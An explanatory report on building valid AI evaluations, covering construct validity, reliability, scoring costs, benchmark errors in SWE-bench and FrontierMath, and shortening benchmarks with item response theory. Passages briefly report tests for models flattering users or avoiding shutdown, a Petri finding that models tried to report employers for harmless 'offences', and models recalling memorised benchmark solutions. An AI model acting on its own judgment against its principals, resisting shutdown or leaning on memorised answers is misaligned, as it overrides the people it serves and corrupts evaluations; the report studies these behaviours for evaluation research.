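# Scalability, generalisability and cost in building valid AI evaluations

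## What an evaluation claims, and what scale, generalisability and cost mean

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks, scores what it does, and supports a claim about the system. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare many systems. Developers use evaluations to check that a change to a model has not broken anything. Customers use the rankings to choose a product, and researchers cite the same figures as evidence of progress in the field. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes many confusions about benchmarks to people treating these purposes as interchangeable. Regulators rely on evaluations too. The European Union's AI Act requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but gives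 little guidance on what the protocols should contain.

People who use evaluation results usually want to know about the ability or tendency behind a score, rather than the score itself. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) gives the example that users and policymakers care much more about whether a model can do mathematics than about how it does on one mathematical benchmark, since that ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Psychologists call an ability or tendency of this kind, such as mathematical skill or medical competence, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators have to infer it from behaviour.

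### From construct to claim

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, is simple enough to show every step of that inference. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 word problems, 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is a word problem. In one from the training portion, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find how many she sold altogether. The response is the text the model produces, usually some working and then a number. The score is 1 if that number exactly matches the reference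 answer, 72, and 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy is its average score over all the test problems. The claim is whatever somebody then says about the model based on that accuracy.

Something can go wrong at each step. A problem may have a wrong reference answer. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors write the problems and other contractors solve them, and kept a problem only if the two answers matched. They estimate that under 2 percent of the problems are broken. Exact matching is nearly free, but it ignores the working, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. This is a defect only if the test is meant to measure reasoning rather than correct answers. The problems require reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues gave their own models a calculator, so a laboratory that leaves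 it out is running a somewhat different test under the same name. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test problems appeared in the training data. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but that people go wrong when they extend the result to "logical reasoning".

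The same accuracy can support one claim and fail to support another. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) separate the argument into data, a claim and a warrant. The data might be that a model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly, and the claim that it has a certain level of ability. The warrant is the justified belief that the test measures that ability and that the scoring rule converts answers into ability correctly. Claiming that model A reasons better than model B needs far more warrant than claiming that it scored higher on a particular set of 500 questions, which needs hardly any.

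Part of that warrant is a definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that starts one step before the chain above, with a background concept, such as all the things people mean by "reasoning". Evaluators narrow it to an explicit definition, called a systematised concept, and only then build an instrument and take measurements. If they skip the narrowing, they cannot tell whether the tasks are the right ones.

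### Validity

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim drawn from a score. The same score can support one claim but not another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying for which claim.

Content validity is the extent to which an evaluation's tasks cover the whole construct. Experts judge this by comparing the tasks with a definition, and no statistic can replace their judgment. A "reasoning" benchmark made up of arithmetic problems has poor content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes how the cost of scoring can cause the problem. A test of whether an AI agent (a system that takes many steps with tools to finish a task) uses its tools well may end up measuring only how often its calls to other software succeed, because a computer can count those. The paper also cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions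 with the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 percent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned reliability of performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis counted only public questions, and laboratories probably do some private testing in these areas, but that is unlikely to account for the whole imbalance.

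Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that people already trust. It can be concurrent, as when an automated score for computer code matches expert reviewers' judgement of the same code, or predictive, as when the score predicts how useful a coding assistant will be to working developers. Every cheap score that stands in for an expensive one depends on this kind of evidence. Finding a trusted measure is difficult because benchmarks are needed only where no good and affordable measure already exists.

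External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, such as for other users, in other languages or outside the laboratory. Truong and Koyejo's example is a model that scores 95 percent on medical questions from textbooks and is then used in a clinic, where the information is noisier and often ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) adds that a test with a good record on people may not carry over to machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. That is fair to human candidates, but language models struggle with larger numbers, and an AIME score would not reveal this weakness.

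Theorists disagree about how these kinds of evidence relate to validity. In the tradition of the psychologist Samuel Messick, validity is a matter of degree and grows with the evidence. In Truong and Koyejo's account, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Evidence then helps people judge whether a test is valid, but does not make it valid. An evaluator with a budget has to work with evidence under either view. Borsboom's condition is still a useful check because it explains why contamination is so damaging. The right answers come from the model's memory and need not involve the ability being tested.

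### Reliability, and the errors that more data leaves in place

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A valid measurement must be reliable, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything, but a reliable measurement may not be valid. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a bathroom scale that is perfectly reliable because it reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. They also imagine a coding benchmark with excellent consistency statistics whose problems came from a popular tutorial site, where the models that score highest are the ones that trained on that site.

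Two sorts of error lie behind the distinction. Random error pushes scores up on one occasion and down on another, and so it shrinks in an average. Systematic error pushes the same way every time. If b is the systematic error, σ² the variance of the random error on one task, and N the number of independent tasks, the expected squared error of the average score is

b² + σ²/N.

Suppose a model would solve 80 percent of all problems of some type, and a lax scoring rule adds 5 points to its score. With 1,000 tasks, the random error is about 1.3 points and the typical total error is about 5.2. With 4,000 tasks, the random error halves, but the total only falls to 5.0. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes low validity as systematic error of this kind, which moves the observed score away from the true one. A familiar example is a model's preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice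 tests, which Truong and Koyejo say "does not average out with more items".

The same limit applies to repeated scoring. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study AI judges, which are language models that score another model's output. A judge may score the same answer differently each time, so they work out how to divide a fixed number of calls among many answers to estimate each score well. They assume that the judge's errors average to zero. If so, more calls bring the estimate closer to the right score, but if the judge favours long answers, more calls make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

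It also matters what there is more of. Generalisability theory, a branch of test statistics that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error by source. For a test with nᵢ tasks and nᵣ judges, the error in comparing models has the variance

σ²(model × task)/nᵢ + σ²(model × judge)/nᵣ + σ²(residual)/(nᵢ·nᵣ).

The middle term covers a judge who is unusually harsh on one particular model, and extra tasks do nothing to it. Truong and Koyejo run a simulation in which the true differences between models have variance 1.0 and the three error components are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Putting those values into the formula gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models:

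| Tasks | Judges | Scores per model | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.92 |

In this example, adding four judges helps far more than adding 1,980 tasks and uses a twentieth as many scores. With different components, adding tasks could help more, so it is worth measuring the components before spending the money. The extra judges would not help if all five shared the same bias.

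### Why scale, generalisability and cost conflict

Scalability is how cheaply and quickly people can extend an evaluation to more tasks, more systems and repeated use. Generalisability is how well its result holds for tasks, users, languages and settings that nobody tested. Evaluators always have to generalise to some extent because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, nobody can test a system on every input or in every condition of use.

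The conflict arises because real use lacks most of the features that make a test easy to extend. Short, self-contained questions with a single right answer cost little to run and almost nothing to score, but a patient's muddled account of a symptom has none of those properties. Bean and colleagues describe a common version of this choice, in which multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free-text answers are more realistic but more expensive to judge. But *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on improving machine-learning methods, notes that an expensive benchmark finds few users and gives developers less help in refining their methods. It reduces the computing involved, but only to settings that still reproduce the published ranking of existing methods. That is a sensible safeguard for known methods, but it gives less assurance about a new method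 whose advantage appears only at a larger scale.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls for testing AI by its usefulness to people over time. The paper grants that this is expensive but disputes that cost should decide the matter. It proposes using simulated users, relying on cheaper proxy scores for everyday development, and spreading the cost over a system's life. It also argues that evaluators should weigh the cost against the harms that a poor test lets through, which is a good reason to spend more on testing a medical system than a toy. But simulated users and proxy scores are again stand-ins for real users and real outcomes, and somebody has to check each of them against what it replaces.

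### Three methods and a cost model

Evaluations differ in price mostly because of who or what does the scoring. El Filali and Bedar sort the scoring methods into three groups. Automated tests use a program to compare an answer with a key, or to run the code that a model has written and see if it works. They are fast and repeatable but work poorly where many different answers would be acceptable. AI judges can score such open-ended answers at scale, either by grading each one or by choosing the better of two, but their verdicts reflect their own biases. Human assessment ranges from a developer's informal testing, through votes by the public, to scoring by people qualified in the field, which El Filali and Bedar regard as the highest-quality form.

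A simple model shows where the money goes:

C = F + M·n·k·(r + g)

C is the total cost. F is the fixed cost of building the evaluation, which covers writing tasks, checking answers and preparing software. M is the number of systems tested, n is the number of tasks, and k is the number of times each system attempts each task. Each attempt costs r to run and g to score, so its marginal cost is r + g.

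Saha and colleagues offer illustrative prices for g, the cost of scoring one answer. Testing ten systems once on each of 1,000 tasks produces 10,000 answers to score. Scoring them costs $50,000 at $5 per human judgement, or $100 at $0.01 per AI judgement. For the price of one human judgement, an evaluator could run the AI judge 500 times, which would cut the random error by a factor of about 22 but leave the judge's bias unchanged.

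The ratio of 500 to 1 applies only to scoring, so the saving on the whole evaluation is smaller. If the systems are agents and each run costs $10, r adds $100,000, and replacing the human scorers cuts the cost of running and scoring by a third, from $150,000 to $100,100. Establishing that an AI judge is trustworthy also adds to F, because someone must first compare its verdicts with those of experts. If that work cost $40,000, the judge would start to pay for itself after about 8,000 judgements. A laboratory that scores every new version of a model will pass that number quickly, but a hospital choosing between two products may never reach it.

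Expert scoring takes time as well as money. At five minutes each, 10,000 judgements take 833 hours, or about two weeks for ten people working full time. If only three people are qualified, the work takes seven weeks, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A larger budget cannot quickly increase the number of specialists in a rare disease. El Filali and Bedar conclude that expert scoring is too slow and too expensive for continuous testing, and they report that in practice experts mostly calibrate or validate cheaper measures.

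An evaluator has to pay F more than once. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a benchmark's validity as declining as AI systems improve and as test items leak or become targets for developers. The cost of replacing the items rises with the ability of the systems, and the paper infers from patterns in wage premiums, which are indirect evidence, that people with the judgement to evaluate such systems are scarce. The problem is still clear from GSM8K. Its makers aimed it at a bright middle-school pupil and could hire contractors to write it, but a test that is hard for a system better at mathematics than most graduates needs authors who are even better than the system.

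## Writing the test tasks: reused, generated and expert-written

An evaluator can take tasks from an existing exam or benchmark, have a language model write them, or pay experts to write them, and the price rises roughly in that order. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists read 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 43.3 percent included new tasks written by hand, 42.6 percent reused data from older benchmarks, 38.2 percent drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2 percent included tasks written by a language model. The categories overlap because most benchmarks mix sources. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's question into a working database query. For scoring, 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1 percent on AI judges and 13.0 percent on human ratings. Only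 16.0 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

These figures describe common practice but do not measure how much it reduces validity. Exact matching is the right way to score a sum with one answer, and an old exam may suit a researcher's claim. To measure any loss of validity, a researcher would have to run a cheap and an expensive version of the same test and compare the results, which the review did not attempt. Applying its categories also took some judgement. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

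### Reusing exams and old benchmarks

Reusing exam questions saves the work of writing tasks and checking the answer key, because the exam board has already done both. The board usually also has a pass mark from human candidates, which gives the evaluator a free human baseline. The disadvantage is that somebody else chose the tasks for another purpose, and a benchmark's name may not accurately describe what it covers.

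In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that takes a description of an application and finds relevant tasks among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed the query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of relevant tasks dropped sharply. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of skill in Go. They also found that models ranked at the top on one benchmark's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on another benchmark's sentence-completion tasks on the same subject. Because the benchmark and the task format both changed, the comparison does not show which one affected the rankings, but a buyer relying on either benchmark alone would not have known that the rankings could differ so much.

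Reusing old tasks also copies their errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems with hostile prompts, describes safety test sets that label harmless requests as harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request helpfully loses safety points on the original test set and on every later benchmark that reuses the prompt.

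Publishers could make such faults easier to find by releasing each model's answer to each task along with the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this and presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks. Evaluators can search this kind of data for questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones, a common sign of a wrong answer key.

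Public tasks may also have been in a model's training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs of this in medical benchmarks by showing fourteen models only a question's answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. Their accuracy was not much lower on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory probably explains only a small part of their scores. The test is indirect, as Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices and may fail to reconstruct one it has seen.

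### What multiple choice adds to a score

Exam questions usually come with answer choices, which make them cheap to score but also easier to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models medical questions with the choices and then without them, using an AI judge to compare each written answer with the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent, and it fell most for the two models in the study that specialise in medicine.

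Blind guessing accounts for less than half of that gap. If the models knew the answers to 50.9 percent of the questions and picked at random among four choices for the rest, they would score about 63 percent. Some of the remaining 19 points probably reflect partial knowledge, since a model that cannot produce a diagnosis may still recognise it or rule out the alternatives. Some may come from the free-response version being too strict. Without the list of choices, a question about which treatment is best can have more than one defensible answer, but the judge accepts only the one in the key. Doctors would presumably also do worse without the choices, so it would be unfair to compare a model's free-response score with a human pass mark from a multiple-choice exam.

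The gap was smaller for questions about current news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 850 paired answers from six models, with 86.9 percent correct when the models were given five options and 70 to 71 percent without them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) shows one way the options help. On some calculation problems, a model calculated a badly wrong number that was not among the options, so it chose the nearest one, which happened to be correct. The version without options also required the models to write a working program, so part of the difference in that study reflects programming skill.

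Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a way to withdraw some of this help while keeping exact scoring. They take several questions about the same passage or topic, merge all their answer choices into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four choices each produce a list of 20. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, to

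15!/20! = 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16),

or about 1 in 1.9 million. A model that truly recognises the right answers should lose nothing, provided that no other choice on the longer list also fits the question. A model that got there by eliminating three weak alternatives now has to eliminate up to 19, some of which are correct answers to neighbouring questions.

All eighteen models they tested lost accuracy. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the strongest model lost 3 points and the two weakest on this measure lost 24, so much of the gap between them had not shown up in ordinary multiple choice. To check whether the longer prompt caused the losses, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong choices with correct answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

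Their method still includes the right answer in the list, so it measures recognition. Only a free-response test comes close to measuring whether a doctor's AI assistant can suggest a diagnosis without being shown options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having a language model check free answers against a reference answer, and reports that this agrees with human graders better than multiple choice does and changes the rankings of several models. Multiple choice is safer for comparing models than for describing what each can do. In the tests by Eltahir and colleagues, the order of models was similar before and after pooling on text benchmarks (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), but less so on image and video benchmarks (0.65 to 0.82).

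Screening can miss questions that a model can answer from the choices alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal questions that had passed a screen designed to remove any that one model could answer this way. With the question text hidden, one model still answered about 49 percent of 400 surviving questions correctly and another about 31 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Such a screen needs several models and has to be repeated when new ones appear.

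### Tasks that language models write

A language model can produce thousands of new questions in an afternoon, at a cost that hardly depends on the subject. Perez and colleagues (2022), many of them at the AI company Anthropic, popularised the approach with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They wanted to test for tendencies that no exam covered, such as flattering the user or wanting to avoid being shut down. One model wrote questions about a tendency and another filtered out the poor ones, which produced 154 sets of questions. Crowdworkers rated the questions as relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels showing which answer displayed the tendency. These ratings are good evidence about individual questions, but much weaker evidence that a set covers all the forms the tendency takes in use, because a rater who sees one question at a time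 cannot notice what is missing.

Newer tools generate whole situations. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user over a conversation of many turns and simulates the results of any tools that the tested model calls. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic tried Petri with 111 scenario descriptions on 14 models. Bloom, which followed in December 2025, needs only a description of the behaviour to be tested. It analyses the description, generates scenarios, runs them and scores how strongly the behaviour appears. Bloom can produce different scenarios on each run. This reduces the risk of memorised answers but makes a test harder to repeat exactly.

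Anthropic's main published check of Bloom against human judgement tested its scoring. Staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the best AI judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.86. This does not show that the scenarios resemble real use, and a result from Petri gives some reason to doubt that they do. In scenarios where models could report their employer's wrongdoing, they sometimes tried to do so even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have been responding partly to the story's structure. The rate of whistleblowing in dramatic scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model does in an ordinary office, particularly if the model recognises the scenario as a test.

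For factual questions, the main worry is accuracy. The paper on item-level data says that model-written benchmarks gain efficiency but lose validity. It bases this claim on other work that questions the quality of generated tasks, and it does not measure the loss itself. Bean and colleagues add that a model may reproduce old test questions from its training data, so generated tasks need a contamination check like any others. These tools seem best suited to finding behaviour that deserves a closer look. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires evidence that the scenarios are typical, which a person usually has to supply.

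### Commissioning experts

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows what a careful expert process involves. Rein and colleagues described it in *GPQA* (2023). Every question went through five steps:

1. A specialist who held or was working towards a doctorate wrote a multiple-choice question and explained the answer.
2. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on its accuracy and difficulty.
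3. The writer revised the question.
4. Another specialist in the field answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from other fields tried it with free use of the web, though not of AI assistants.

The specialists' answers help check the answer key. If specialists cannot arrive at the stated answer, it may be wrong or the question may be unclear. The outsiders' answers show whether a question needs expertise or only a good search. Rein and colleagues paid bonuses tied to these outcomes, which gave writers a reason to aim for questions that only specialists would answer correctly. Specialists answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, while outsiders answered 34 percent correctly, despite spending more than half an hour on each question on average.

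The process needs six people per question. For the 448 questions in the main set, the outsiders' attempts alone took more than 670 hours. Some keys may still be wrong, since specialists disagreed with 35 percent of them. Rein and colleagues reviewed those cases and concluded that the specialists had clearly made mistakes in some. Allowing for these mistakes raises the specialists' agreement with the keys to 74 percent. In the remaining quarter or so, the question may be faulty or may have been too hard for that specialist. They dealt with this partly by selection. Their strictest subset, with 198 questions, generally keeps only those that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders missed. This makes the keys more trustworthy, but it probably also removes the parts of scientific work on which competent scientists disagree.

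### Errors in expensive benchmarks

Three recent audits suggest that expert effort is a weaker guarantee of good test tasks than it appears. Two of them cover benchmarks that test whether a model can repair or extend real software.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report with the developers' fix. The model is given the report and the code, and succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. Reusing project records kept the cost down, but each task's tests had been written to check the developers' particular fix. To clean up the benchmark, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks in 2024, three to a task (about 5,100 reviews), and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

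The reviewers missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team confirmed the faults they found. In 59.4 percent of the 138, the tests or the description were so flawed that even an excellent programmer would struggle to pass. The most common fault was a test that required unstated details. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out, including one task where the tests covered three faults and the description only one.

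The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The 59.4 percent rate cannot be applied to all 500 tasks, because the audited tasks were ones that a strong model kept failing, and faults are bound to be common among those. Even so, 82 faulty tasks are enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

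A model could pass some of the faulty tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the task did not mention. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions. Models that remember the fix have an advantage when a test requires a name they could not guess, so faulty tests and memorisation make each other worse.

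OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, and later withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4 percent), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 percent. It has a commercial interest in how benchmarks rank its models, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks could not be solved as written. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which probably explains some of the difference.

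The leading pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent by then. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least a third of those must count as passed. Some of these passes presumably come from lenient tests that accept incomplete work, and others may come from memorised solutions. The errors therefore both inflate and deflate scores, so subtracting the broken tasks would not correct a published score.

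SWE-bench Pro also used a program to draw its tasks from project histories, so these two cases mostly show how hard it is to repair material collected this way. FrontierMath is a better test of commissioned work, because professional mathematicians wrote and vetted its original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42 percent of problems.

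That figure covers repairs as well as deletions. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Errors were about as common in the most advanced tier as in the rest, but they were harder to fix. Epoch removed 7 of that tier's 50 problems, compared with 5 of the 300 easier ones. This is roughly what one would expect if fewer people can check harder problems.

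### Task writing as a recurring cost

Even a set of tasks without errors loses validity as models improve. In the economic model of *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a system of true quality q receives the score

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where ξ is systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. When B falls, the noise grows. Validity is a sum over the benchmark's tasks:

B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ).

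Here ωⱼ is the weight of task j, θⱼ is its difficulty and c is the capability of the best current systems. The term zⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task has leaked or become a target for developers. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability, because a task that every system passes, or every system fails, cannot distinguish between them. As c rises, the older tasks contribute less. Replacements need a difficulty near c, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes that the cost of writing them rises at an increasing rate as c rises. If a benchmark with validity B loses a share δ of it in each period, its owner has to add δB of new validity per period to keep the total constant.

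In the cost model of the previous section, this makes part of F a recurring cost. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks that cost $500 each, for a total of $250,000. If 40 percent of them go stale every year and the price of a new task rises by 30 percent a year, replacing 200 tasks costs $130,000 in the first year, $169,000 in the second and about $220,000 in the third. After three years, the owner has spent about twice the original sum on replacements. These numbers are invented, but benchmarks can age quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

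The argument depends on the definition of validity. In the model, a benchmark that every leading system passes has almost no validity left, which makes sense if the purpose is to rank those systems. But if a hospital wants to know whether a product can calculate drug doses, the hospital may get the information it needs from a test that all the candidates pass. Benchmarks for minimum competence can therefore last much longer than the model implies, provided that the answers have not leaked.

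The equations also only partly capture the effect of leaks. In them, a leaked task lowers B, which makes scores noisier, while systematic error is a separate quantity that stays fixed. But memorised answers push scores up, which is a systematic error that extra tasks do not remove. Buying new tasks while keeping the leaked ones in the average would leave much of that error in place.

The assumption about rising prices has some support. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This shows that harder work pays better per hour, but not that the cost of a useful test task rises at an increasing rate as AI models improve, which the cost model requires. *The Benchmark Ceiling* itself lists the link between evaluators' credentials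 and task difficulty as an open question.

Developers can also make a test harder more cheaply by changing the answer choices instead of writing new questions. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the choices in GPQA, the share of five-question groups that the best model got entirely right fell from 55 to 35 percent. Removing the choices would probably cut scores further. These methods only delay the expense of writing new questions. A model that has memorised an answer can still find it on a longer list, and the best model still got 81 percent of individual questions right after pooling, even though the test kept the model's step-by-step reasoning to a minimum.

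*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that most of an ageing benchmark's remaining value lies in its hardest tasks, which it expects to be the least contaminated. The audits suggest this is optimistic. In SWE-bench Verified, the tasks that a strong model kept failing were often broken, and some of the nearly impossible ones could be solved mainly from memory. The budget for renewing a benchmark therefore has to cover checking tasks as well as writing them. Checking may be getting cheaper, since AI agents found most of the faults that engineers found in SWE-bench Pro, and an AI-assisted review started the correction of FrontierMath.

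To slow the ageing, *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping live tasks secret while publishing how experts write and check them. Secrecy should reduce leaks, but it also means fewer people can find mistakes. One outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read its public tasks. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and its corrected version came out more than fifteen months after the main collection was complete.

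## Shortening benchmarks by testing on fewer tasks

Running an existing benchmark costs M·n·k·(r + g) in the cost model above, so halving the number of tasks, n, halves the cost. This cost can be large even for plain question answering. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues reported in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that HELM, a suite of language tests that Stanford University released in 2022, could cost over $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time per model. Developers also test many saved versions of a model during training, and this testing can take more computing than the training itself.

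### Why a few tasks can rank many models

Large benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. If nearly every model that solves one task also solves another, running both adds little to running one. Tasks that every model passes, or every model fails, do not affect the ranking. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that running fewer than 20 percent of the tasks in GSM8K and some other popular benchmarks gives results close to those of the full set. It finds no share of tasks that is safe to use in every case, because the amount of repetition depends on which models take the test and what the evaluator wants to know.

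The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to use a random sample of its questions. If a model has accuracy p on the full benchmark, its score on n random questions has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 100, that is 4.6 percentage points. The length of the full benchmark hardly affects this error, so a longer benchmark can be cut by a larger proportion. But an evaluator usually draws only one sample, which may be unrepresentative, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) offers a theory of why the risk of a large error persists.

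Weak models can be ranked less precisely than strong ones, because few people care whether a model ranks 27th or 30th out of 40. Perlitz and colleagues therefore designed Flash-HELM, a version of HELM that tests weaker models on fewer examples. It first tests a model on 20 examples and estimates the range of ranks the model could hold, given the error in so small a sample. If the best rank in that range is 20th or worse, testing stops. Otherwise, testing continues with samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 examples and finally the full set, with a stricter cut-off each time.

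For seven models added to HELM later, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to those from the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that cutting computation by a factor of 100 to 200 nearly preserved HELM's ranking. These figures are for models from 2022 and 2023, and seven models make a small test. The saving is also smallest for models competing for first place, whose results people care about most, because they have to go through every stage. Even the full HELM could not reliably identify the best of its top models. Perlitz and colleagues estimate that a different but equally reasonable choice of subject areas would have swapped the top two models about 22 percent of the time.

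Another approach is to test only on representative tasks, called anchor items. An evaluator takes the results of many earlier models and groups questions that the same models got right. The question nearest the centre of each group becomes its anchor, weighted by the group's size. If a group holds 300 of 14,000 questions, its anchor contributes about 2 percent of the final score. The original version, Anchor Points, grouped questions by how confident the models were in the right answer. According to Hugging Face, it could rank 87 combinations of models and prompts on a language-understanding benchmark using 1 to 30 examples.

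### Item response theory

Item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT, goes further and models the chance that a given model solves a given task:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty (not systematic error, as earlier). When θ = b, the model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. If a is near zero, every model has close to an even chance, while a task with a high a splits the models into those that pass and those that fail. Evaluators estimate θ, a and b from a table of earlier models' right and wrong answers.

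The theory also gives the amount of information that one task provides about ability:

I = a²P(1 − P).

Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1.5, a task whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information. The table shows how this falls as the model's ability rises above the task's difficulty.

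| Model's ability above task difficulty (θ − b) | Chance of a correct answer | Information per task | Tasks needed to match 100 well-matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 100 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 168 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 553 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 | 2,300 |

Each task gives about 23 times less information about a model that is 3 units stronger. An evaluator can still predict that the model will score about 99 percent on similar questions, but can no longer tell from its answers how far its ability exceeds the questions' difficulty, or whether it is better than another model that also scores 99 percent. A subset that separated last year's models well is therefore of little use for measuring the ability of a much better one.

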